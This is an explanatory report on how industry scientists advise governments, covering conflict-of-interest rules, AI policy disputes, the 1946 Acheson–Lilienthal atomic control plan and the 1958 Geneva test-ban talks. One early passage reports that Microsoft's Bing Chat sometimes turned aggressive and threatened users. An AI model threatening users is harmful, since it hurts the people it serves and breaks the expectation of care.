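# When technical leaders from industry shape international AI governance

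## How company scientists come to advise governments, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Governments that regulate a new technology, or negotiate with other governments about it, often rely on scientists and engineers who work for the companies involved. Company engineers helped draft the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. Chemical and drug companies later sent experts to weapons treaty talks, and since 2023 people from AI companies have joined panels, signed pledges and taken government posts. In this report, a company scientist is a scientist or engineer who works for, has recently left, or owns a large share of a company with a stake in the policy.

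People tend to confuse the question of whether company scientists who advise governments changed anything with the question of whether their employers' interests biased their advice. Evidence that answers one question often has no bearing on the other.

### Why governments ask

Governments mostly ask company scientists for advice because the companies have the knowledge. In AI, a few frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) own the models, much of the computing power behind them and the records of how people use them. Few universities can afford to train such a model. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the data a government would most want is proprietary, and that research on advanced AI moves too fast for peer review to keep up.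 It adds that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could influence what companies choose to share.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. The assistant sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on their causes, so an official who wanted to know them had to ask someone at Microsoft.

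Turning to professors instead of company scientists solves only part of the problem. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top twenty organisations by papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Casper and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that a large majority of the academic computer scientists examined had at some time taken money or a job from a big technology company.

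Regulators also turn to experts in the regulated industry partly because they lack expertise and resources themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the view that existing American agencies have too little of both to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively. Treaties create a similar need, because verification, or checking that the parties keep an agreement, takes people who know what a normal factory or laboratory looks like from the inside.

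### Six routes

Company scientists get a say in policy in at least six ways:

- They take a government post. Geoffrey Irving, for example, went from Google DeepMind to the British government's AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist. In Britain the most senior such post is that of chief scientific adviser, the official who advises the prime minister and cabinet on scientific evidence.
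- They advise part-time and keep their outside work. David Sacks, an investor rather than a scientist, advised President Trump on AI from 2025 while remaining at his venture capital firm.
- They join a national delegation and speak for their country. Company engineers fill many of the national seats on the AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies.
- They sit on an expert panel, usually in a personal capacity, which means as individuals and not as representatives of an employer or a government. People from industry were among the senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks that Britain commissioned in 2023.
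- They sign a pledge, often after helping to word it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include testing models before release.
- They talk to a leader in private. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street.

Some also attend unofficial talks, which diplomats call track two, where scientists from rival countries meet and report back to their governments without negotiating for them.

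These routes carry very different formal powers. An official may be able to approve a policy, a delegate usually works under instructions, and a chief executive at a private meeting has no formal power to decide anything. Their influence doesn't necessarily follow the same order.

### Presence and real influence

An adviser has influenced a policy if a decision, text or number in it would have been different without them. The best evidence is successive drafts, dated memoranda, minutes and the recollections of colleagues with no reason to flatter the adviser. An adviser's own memoir is weaker evidence, and a membership list shows only that the adviser belonged to the group.

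In American rulemaking, a group whose comments are cited has not necessarily influenced the rule. Federal agencies must consider public comments on a proposed rule before they make it final. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love explains that they were building a record that would stand up in court.

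The opposite mistake is to assume that a company caused a policy just because the company likes it. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The officials may already have wanted the same rule.

This method probably understates the influence of people who kept a subject off the agenda, because a rule that nobody drafted leaves no drafts to compare. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about industry influence on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, more often than advocacy (13) or the capture of academic research (10). The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, lopsided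 regulation or none.

### What a conflict of interest is

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, reported on doctors and researchers with financial ties to drug and device companies. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of that report, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one.

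For someone who advises a government, the primary interest is the public's. Secondary interests include salary, shares and the employer's success, as well as reputation and loyalty to friends. The committee considered most of these legitimate in themselves. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate fairly. The committee did not claim that money corrupts more than ambition does.

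The definition concerns a risk, so a conflict exists even if it never distorts anyone's judgment. Bias is the distortion itself. An engineer with a fortune in company shares may judge a question well, while a professor with no shares may be badly biased towards a theory she has defended for twenty years. People accused of a conflict often answer that money would never sway them, or that critics should look at their decisions. The committee thought both answers missed the point. Outsiders cannot reliably read motives, a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive, and the few people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

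The committee also advised against separating "actual" from "perceived" conflicts, as many codes of conduct do. The distinction suggests that a conflict becomes real only once judgment has gone wrong, which is already misconduct or close to it. A loose category of perceived conflicts also lets people treat uninformed suspicion as an accusation. On this view, an adviser has an actual conflict as soon as they own shares whose price the decision could move. "Perceived conflict" is then a fair name for cases in which outsiders suspect an interest that does not exist, perhaps because few people noticed that the adviser sold the shares years ago. Even mistaken suspicion can reduce public confidence, which conflict rules also exist to protect.

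The National Academies committee judged the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm could follow. The likelihood depends on the value of the interest, the length and depth of the relationship, and the person's freedom to decide. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences reach, and whether anyone independent checks the work. By these criteria, a founder who has most of his wealth in one AI company and alone sets the size at which models come under a safety rule has a severe conflict, while a salaried engineer from the same company who explains to a panel of thirty how data centres measure their electricity use has a mild one.

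### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and waiver

Governments have four main ways of handling a conflict, and each leaves something over.

Disclosure means stating one's interests to the appointing body or to the public. The committee regarded it as usually necessary but never sufficient. The audience still has to work out how the interest affected the advice, and mostly cannot. A disclosure can also be too vague to help, as in the committee's example of a form that reports payments "over $20,000" when the true amount is $200,000. If only the appointing body sees the form, as may happen under rules like the one for the UN's scientific panel on AI, the public has to trust that body's judgment.

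Recusal means staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests. It works when the interest is narrow, such as a single contract or drug licence. It works badly for an adviser from a frontier AI company, whose interest covers the whole field. The adviser would have to sit out most AI policy discussions, and those discussions would lose the adviser's expertise. Recusal also does not undo any earlier influence the adviser had on how the question was framed.

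Divestment, which means selling the shares or giving up the post that creates the interest, removes the financial conflict but not friendships, habits of thought or the hope of returning to the company. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell, and some candidates will refuse an advisory post if they have to divest.

A waiver is official permission to take part despite an interest. In the committee's medical example, a hospital may let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design the first trial, because the trial may be less safe without her. The committee thought such cases should be exceptional, with benefits that exceed the risks and safeguards that reduce them. American law on part-time advisers also allows waivers. A waiver does not remove the conflict, and it leaves the judgment to the official who grants it, who may strongly want that particular adviser.

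### Seventeen authors and five company ties

On 24 September 2024, seventeen researchers published a short article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), while SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, awaited the governor's decision. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They also asked for more research on risk, more openness from developers and a system of early warnings. The article listed only a university or research institute beside each name.

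Casper and colleagues pointed out in February 2025 that five of the article's seventeen authors had company ties it left out. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl), and Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale). Future AI regulation might affect any of these companies. The authors had added a note in October 2024 that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal, but it named no companies.

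A reader who learns this can conclude that the five had a conflict of interest, since a law on AI could raise or lower the value of their companies. She can also conclude that the authors withheld information she needed to weigh their advice. The ties were "undisclosed" in that the article omitted them, but they were not secret. Pineau's job at Meta, for example, was public knowledge.

She cannot conclude that the five were biased, that they wrote the sentence about evidence, or that the sentence is wrong. The other twelve signed the same text, and one of them, Arvind Narayanan, was similarly sceptical about predicting AI catastrophe in a book he published that year with Sayash Kapoor. It is even unclear which position would serve the five authors' companies. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and delay would suit a company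 that dislikes a bill. But large established companies sometimes gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and the five authors' companies were of very different sizes.

Influence is harder still to establish. Five days after the article appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and named Li among the experts who would help the state develop safeguards. This could suggest influence, but several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, had already raised much the same objection in an open letter to him. Without papers from the governor's office, nobody can say whether the veto or its wording would have been different if the seventeen had stayed silent.

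The authors do not appear to have answered the criticism in print, although Casper and colleagues thank two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions. In July 2025 all seventeen published again on the same theme with three new co-authors. Whether or not the criticism was the reason, the acknowledgments this time listed company positions, including those of Li, Stoica and Liang. They also listed ties for authors outside the original five, such as Song, the founder of Oasis Labs, so the count of five may have been too low, though some of these ties could be newer than the first article. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford scorecard of how much AI companies reveal, goes further and discloses individual authors' ties using a deliberately broad definition of a conflict.

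### The dispute over company experts

People who want company scientists to advise governments argue that these scientists know things governments would otherwise not know. The International AI Safety Report relied only on published sources, and Pouget and colleagues list its inability to take in proprietary data among its limitations. A panel that follows such a rule can describe the most advanced systems only as they were when information about them was last published. Regulators also seem to value technical detail. In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency highly valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

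Opponents of letting company scientists advise governments fear that AI companies will write the rules that govern them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, counted 249 instances of mechanisms by which AI companies capture policy, most often by shaping how people talk about regulation or by evading and contesting existing law. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the research, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, also mentions former policymakers who go on to advise AI companies or work for them. The prospect of such a job is a conflict of interest for officials still in office.

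Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American requests for views on AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. This is evidence against one theory of regulatory capture, which predicts that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature, but it also weakens the argument that companies should be involved because of their expertise. Citations are a poor measure of what only a company knows, however, since an engineer who reports an internal test has nothing to cite. The study also did not measure what the comments achieved, and companies can influence governments through lobbying, the press and congressional testimony as well.

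Much of the disagreement is about whether a government can learn what company scientists know without letting them make part of the decision. Wei and colleagues think it partly can, and recommend more technical expertise inside government and civil society, independent funding and stricter ethics rules. Those reforms take years, and AI models change within months. Dickinson argues instead that if agencies know too little and large companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, legislators should write fewer laws for particular technologies and rely on general ones.

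In a 2007 book, the American political scientist Roger Pielke named several roles that scientists play when they advise governments. An "honest broker" widens the range of options before a decision-maker, an "issue advocate" narrows it towards a favourite, and a "science arbiter" answers factual questions. Tran and colleagues class business commenters as issue advocates, which is a large inference from citation counts because their data do not record which options a comment supports. The terms work better for individuals whose written advice survives, because readers can check whether they laid out choices that would have hurt their employer.

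In 1992 another political scientist, Peter Haas, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes and standards of evidence, and who pursue a common policy aim. Governments rely on such networks when they are unsure what to do. Company and university scientists can belong to the same network. When a company scientist gives the advice that most of the profession would give, the employer's interest may explain very little of it. But if the profession gets much of its money from industry, industry's interests may already have partly influenced its views.

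General arguments of this kind rarely settle a particular case. It is more useful to ask what the company people could decide, what would have been different without them, what their employers stood to gain or lose, and how the appointing body handled that interest. Employers' gains and losses need careful assessment, because the same rule can cost a company money and keep its competitors out.

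## 1946: company engineers help draft a plan for international control of atomic energy

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to recommend ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, had promised to support international control but had no plan for it. Secretary of State James Byrnes had already asked a committee led by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to study safeguards. The committee included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. On 23 January it appointed a Board of Consultants to do the detailed work.

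David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer, chaired the board. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was its main scientific authority. The other three members came from companies. Charles Thomas was vice-president and technical director of the chemical company Monsanto. Harry Winne was the General Electric vice-president in charge of engineering policy. Chester Barnard, who was not an engineer, was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company.

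Monsanto and General Electric were heavily involved in atomic work. Thomas was a plutonium chemist and Winne a Manhattan Project veteran, according to the Nuclear Museum. Monsanto had made polonium for the bomb's trigger and was running the Clinton laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, under a contract it later gave up, according to Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*. General Electric had supplied electrical equipment for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and in September 1946 it took over the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State. New Jersey Bell had no comparable role, although its sister company Bell Laboratories had helped with uranium separation. The government owned the main plants and the companies worked under contract, so their stake was mostly in future contracts and any private atomic industry that might follow.

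The five consultants worked almost exclusively on the plan for seven weeks. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, revised their draft after long discussions with Acheson's committee, and finished on 16 March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) sets out their plan and is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The consultants had no power to decide anything, and Byrnes published the report as a basis for public discussion, not as American policy.

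### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants began with the obvious plan in early 1946, which was for countries to promise not to build bombs and for international inspectors to check, but they unanimously gave it up. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector in a lawful plutonium plant would have to find out what its operators meant to do with the product. He would need to know as much as they did. Because the field changed quickly, he would also have little chance of finding a factory that worked on a principle he had never heard of.

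The consultants thought the human difficulties were even worse. One estimate was that a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary kind, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also see industrial secrets, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. Able people would not want such an "immense and dreary task". Whenever inspectors asked a question, they would imply that the host government might be lying, and governments that feared one another would have a reason to cheat.

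The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body could mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would break the rules, and nobody would have to judge its purpose. This looked practical because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium, the other useful element, needed uranium to get started. Rich deposits of either also seemed to occur only under special geological conditions.

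### What the Atomic Development Authority would own and run

The international body would be an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also build and operate the plants that made plutonium and uranium-235, the two materials that can fuel a bomb. The plants would be spread among countries to keep a strategic balance. Only the Authority could study atomic explosives, since the consultants wanted it to be the first to know of any new danger.

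The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and making the weapon itself. Governments, universities and companies could carry out all other activities under licence. Radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors were clearly safe.

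Large power reactors were a marginal case, which the consultants classed as safe if they burned only "denatured" fuel leased from the Authority and their structure contained no uranium or thorium that could turn into new explosive. A government that diverted the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. The safe reactors would depend on fuel from the Authority's own plants, which would produce about as much power as the safe reactors did. So if atomic power grew large, roughly half of it would be an international monopoly and the other half could be open to competition.

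### Denaturing

Denaturing meant mixing plutonium or uranium-235 with another form of the same element that spoiled the material for bombs but not for reactors. The consultants wrote that no known method could make a bomb from denatured material without first removing the additive, which would take complex installations and skilled engineers. They warned that later developments might change this.

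The warning got less attention in public discussion. Groves soon called together a group of Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to say how much safety denaturing offered. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, the group concluded that denaturing alone could not remove the danger. The consultants had never claimed that it could, but their distinction between safe and dangerous reactors depended heavily on denaturing.

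The idea has held up fairly well for uranium, since most power reactors now run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. It failed for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a good deal of the isotope that would have served as the additive. The part of the plan that offered most to private companies therefore depended on its weakest technical claim. Wishful thinking by people from industry may have played a role, although Oppenheimer, who did not work in industry, also accepted the claim, and Thomas helped correct the public's impression of it.

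### What the company men contributed

The consultants reported unanimously and did not say who had proposed what. According to *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, the board followed Oppenheimer's lead in making the Authority the centre of the plan. The company men therefore seem to have played a smaller part, though its extent is uncertain.

Some passages read like the work of managers. The consultants compared the Authority with a business corporation, wanted plant layouts and audits that would make theft easy to detect, and argued that a growing enterprise attracts better staff than a police force does, citing the airlines. Thomas, Winne and Barnard knew a lot about such matters, but so did Lilienthal, who ran a large public corporation, and style alone is not enough to attribute sentences to the company men.

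Some company influence may have come earlier. The consultants took their view of peaceful uses largely from an unpublished report by Oppenheimer and three other physicists, who had consulted Thomas and Zay Jeffries, a General Electric metallurgist. Those physicists did not expect the supply or cost of materials to limit atomic power significantly, and they expected demonstration units within a few years. But they also thought atomic energy would probably be more valuable as a research tool than as a source of power, a view that would not have promoted an electrical company's business.

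The company men changed their minds. The five had been "far apart at the outset", and all had doubted that an international monopoly could work. Yet the three executives signed a plan for public, international ownership of the core of a new industry. Their signatures probably made the plan harder to dismiss as physicists' idealism, though nobody can measure that.

The plan could have helped or hurt their employers. The Authority would have taken over plants like Hanford, so General Electric might have lost a contract or gained a new customer. Licences for private power reactors would have suited a company that made generating equipment. By the National Academies committee's criteria, this was a fairly mild conflict of interest, because the consultants only advised and Acheson's committee, which had no company members, reviewed their drafts. Acheson's committee also disclosed the interest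 by printing each man's company post at the front of the report. There is no sign that it asked anyone to sit out the discussions of private power.

### Baruch's changes

Two days after the consultants finished, President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position at the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress, Wu attributes the choice mainly to politics. Many in Congress feared that the administration would give away atomic information, and they trusted Baruch. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had assured the committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards.

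Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan, and accepted the job only after Truman and Byrnes convinced him that they would consider his own views. He brought in the investment bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, the journalist Herbert Swope and the mining geologist Fred Searls. He also asked the consultants to remain available, but they declined, partly to keep the right to oppose him in public. Hancock had argued against keeping them because he thought scientists carried their inflexibility into politics. After that, the engineers from Monsanto and General Electric had little say.

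On 14 June Baruch presented the American proposal. He kept the Authority and most of its functions but added penalties. The consultants had designed the system to give early warning, so that other countries could respond alone or together. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift and sure punishment" for specified violations, with no member of the Security Council able to veto it.

A note of a talk with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April shows the thinking behind the penalties. Oppenheimer believed that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the agreement. Hancock, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, doubted it, because everyone had known that Germany and Japan were rearming before the war and the other powers had not prepared. This was a reasonable political argument. Some officials still thought it was the wrong time to discuss penalties. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James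 E. Doyle*, advised Acheson that it was unwise even to bring up enforcement while the commission was still exploring what control would involve.

Baruch also loosened the language on ownership. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australia's minister for external affairs sent his government the text, which offered the Authority "managerial control or ownership" of potentially dangerous activities. An Authority with only managerial control could leave mines in private hands. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the consultants had already allowed the Authority to lease deposits instead of buying them, though they wanted it to do all the mining itself. A July 1946 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, still described Baruch as recommending international ownership of the mineral sources.

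### Fred Searls and the mining interest

Searls had worked for Newmont Mining since 1925 and became its president in 1947, according to the Mining Foundation of the Southwest's *Fred Searls, Jr*. During the war he served under Eberstadt as a "dollar-a-year man", an executive who works for the government at nominal pay. The United Nations (1946) listed him as an associate American representative on the commission. He was the closest to a company scientist on Baruch's team. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, Oppenheimer's biographers, later linked the team's dislike of international mine ownership to Newmont and described Baruch as an investor in the company too.

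Searls clearly had a conflict of interest, but it is much less clear that this explains the new wording, because other motives would have led to much the same sentence. An Authority that took over uranium deposits would have taken property from mine owners, and "managerial control" might have let them keep some of it. But there was also a good technical reason to be flexible. Uranium often occurs with gold, copper or vanadium, so a rule that gave the Authority every uranium deposit could have given it gold mines as well, and Searls was better placed to see this than a physicist. Bankers and mining men may also have disliked public ownership on principle, whatever shares they held.

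Searls's conflict was narrow, and little would have been lost if he had recused himself from the question of mines and advised on everything else. Baruch does not appear to have asked him to do so. By Hancock's account, Oppenheimer thought the whole problem easier because "there are no vested interests outside of our own". If Oppenheimer meant companies, he overlooked Union Minière, the Belgian firm that had supplied much of the uranium for the bomb from its mine in the Congo.

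The mining interest does not explain the penalties or the attack on the veto, because neither benefited mine owners. The softer wording is also unlikely to have hurt the plan in Moscow, since Soviet negotiators objected to foreign control over their industry and looser control should have troubled them less.

### The vote, and why the plan failed

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order, with a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, followed by a system of control. He also refused to give up the veto. In July he rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. The commission's scientific committee then found no technical reason to think control impossible, but it did not consider political feasibility, which experts at Geneva in 1958 would also try to leave aside.

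In December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. Baruch and his team resigned soon afterwards. The report still needed the agreement of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it and did so in 1948. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

The consultants' plan was open to a serious objection even before Baruch, under whom they refused to serve, changed it. The Australian delegation to the United Nations complained in its *Cablegram from Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* that countries would hand over control of their raw materials in return for an undated American promise to share its know-how, factories and weapons. According to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers*, Evatt made a similar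 point to Commonwealth leaders. He thought other countries would learn about American weapons only when they could have found out for themselves.

The Americans had reason to be cautious. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first stage of disclosure might cut a year from a capable country's five-year bomb programme, and it stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start. The Soviet government, already working on its own bomb, had little reason to accept such terms. In April Oppenheimer himself had called the plan "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet system, but he favoured making an honourable offer anyway to find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate. The outcome would therefore probably have been the same without the company engineers, and perhaps without the financiers.

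### What historians and AI researchers draw from the case

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, reviews the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. It finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support can be weak and cynical. In 1946 the United States had both a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs, two conditions that, according to an extract in BlueDot's compilation *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, help such schemes become official policy.

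Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts may be critical but need to be politically savvy. The consultants illustrate the problem. They left the question of how to win other nations' agreement to later negotiations, and their published report did not include Oppenheimer's doubts about the Soviet system. The lesson has limits, because Baruch's team had far more political experience and got no further with the Soviet Union.

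Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, has relied mainly on the kind of inspection the consultants thought inadequate. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

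## 1957 to 1963: scientists and the nuclear test ban

After the plan for international ownership failed, governments looked for smaller steps, and by 1957 a ban on nuclear tests was the most promising one. It would slow the development of new weapons and reduce radioactive fallout, which frightened people in many countries. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than nine thousand scientists. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same.

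The American government had long refused any arms agreement it could not verify, so it needed to know whether instruments could detect a secret nuclear test. It sent scientists to Geneva to study the question with their Soviet counterparts at the Conference of Experts, which met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western side. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call the conference the first case in which scientists received an independent negotiating task under the heading of a technical investigation.

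### Lawrence and Teller argue for more tests

Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had founded the University of California Radiation Laboratory. In 1952 he and Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb, set up its branch at Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons and needed tests to find out whether they worked. The university ran the laboratory for the government, so neither man was a company scientist, but they had at least as direct a stake in testing as any company did.

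In June 1957 Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and their colleague Mark Mills told President Eisenhower at the White House that a few more years of testing could produce "clean" weapons with very little fallout. Their argument turned fallout, the main objection to testing, into a reason for more of it. Eisenhower repeated the argument in public within days.

Early in 1958 Teller published a book with Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded mainly by Air Force contracts. They played down the danger of fallout and compared a test ban to Prohibition. They argued that the United States would keep the agreement while a dictatorship could cheat in secret. Jacobson and Stein observe that Teller's attitudes had little to do with science or technology. They were a judgment about the Soviet government, which Teller was entitled to make but no better qualified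 to make than a diplomat.

Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist, supported a test ban. In early 1958 he chaired a government panel of weapons and detection specialists, which concluded that the United States could police a ban and that continued testing would narrow its lead over the Soviet Union. When Bethe presented the panel's report to the National Security Council, the members spent about forty minutes on the military balance and about five on detection, although the report gave the two subjects equal space.

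### Choosing the delegation

Eisenhower proposed technical talks in a letter to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev on 28 April 1958. The State Department drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons work, and few officials expected Khrushchev to accept. When he did, U.S. officials had about five weeks to prepare.

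At a May meeting, according to the State Department's record, officials discussed candidates for chairman. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted a scientist of high standing who could settle differences among colleagues. Philip Farley, who handled disarmament for the department, wanted to avoid "extremists" but thought a known supporter of a ban might be safer than an opponent, because the Soviet Union could not then blame the choice of chairman if the talks failed. Another official, Gerard Smith, warned against anyone with a reputation as a "weaponeer". Herbert Scoville of the CIA suggested Fisk, describing him as an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, and nobody is recorded as mentioning Bell.

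Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, wanted Teller in Geneva, but met so much resistance that he proposed Lawrence instead. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, chose Fisk, whom others regarded as neutral, and Robert Bacher, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who mildly favoured a ban. Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference and died soon afterwards. The Livermore scientists among the advisers kept in frequent touch with Teller by cable and telephone, so he could still make his views known in Geneva.

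### What the experts had to settle

In early June Dulles told Fisk, Lawrence and Bacher that their task was purely technical. According to the State Department's note of the conversation, officials in Washington, not the three scientists, would decide whether a particular system was good enough. Dulles and Killian had agreed in May that the experts should describe several possible systems, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, for political leaders to choose from.

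This was a sensible division of labour, but the experts lacked the information they needed to keep to it. No detection system could catch every test, so someone had to decide how large an explosion the United States could accept missing. Several scientists had urged the administration to settle this threshold before the conference, but it had not done so. It also had not told the experts what status their report would have. They had orders to seek detection stations in China without naming the country, because the United States did not recognise its communist government, so they spoke of a "worldwide" system.

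Officials had no American position, so they do not seem to have been hiding one from the delegation. Dulles told reporters that he foresaw no need for political guidance and sent three fairly junior State Department officers. The Soviet delegation included the senior diplomat Semen Tsarapkin, who never spoke in the formal sessions but clearly helped decide the delegation's position.

### Explosion or earthquake

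Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect because they spread radioactive debris and made pressure waves that travelled a long way. A deep underground test could trap its debris, leaving only ground shaking to detect, which could be mistaken for one of the thousands of earthquakes that occur each year.

Seismologists tried to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement on the seismograph. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, masses of rock slide past each other, and some stations usually record a pull first. A clear pull at one station therefore suggests an earthquake. But the first movement from a small or distant event can be so faint that the ground's constant trembling hides it. The next movement is a pull even after an explosion, so seismologists who miss the first one can mistake a bomb for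 an earthquake.

Almost everything the experts knew about underground tests came from one explosion, an American test in Nevada in September 1957 called Rainier. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. On-site inspection, which meant sending a team to look for radioactive material, would be slow. Investigators knew exactly where the Rainier bomb had gone off, and they still took more than two months to find radioactive material.

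### The network agreed at Geneva

Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet side, proposed a network of 100 to 110 stations. Western scientists estimated that it would correctly identify only 5 percent of one-kiloton underground explosions and half of five-kiloton ones. Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of RAND then calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations. Fedorov made it clear that Moscow would not accept that many.

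William Penney, a British physicist, presented the compromise. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which Scoville, an adviser to the delegation, wrote for fellow intelligence officers, describes the proposed network. It would have 160 to 170 land stations, 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships. Each station would need about 30 specialists. Stations would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and further apart elsewhere, and 15 to 20 of them would be in the Soviet Union.

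The experts expected the network to have a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions down to one kiloton, except underground. It would recognise about 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons as earthquakes, but few of the smaller ones. Each year, 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more would remain doubtful, and the control organisation could send inspectors to the site of any event it suspected was a test.

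Getting this far took concessions from the Soviet delegates, who accepted foreign staff on their territory, the principle of inspection, and air-sampling flights with foreign observers on board. Scoville writes that before the conference, many American delegates suspected the Soviet Union of wanting a weak system so that it could test in secret. They changed their minds partly because Soviet scientists had pressed for a system that could detect tests as small as one kiloton, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want.

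### How a technical report became a political commitment

On 5 August Fisk suggested a report that described all three networks, which was close to what Dulles and Killian had wanted. Fedorov would agree only to a report that described one network. Fisk then tried hard to find out whether Washington considered Penney's network an acceptable risk, but could not get an answer. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend a network much like Penney's.

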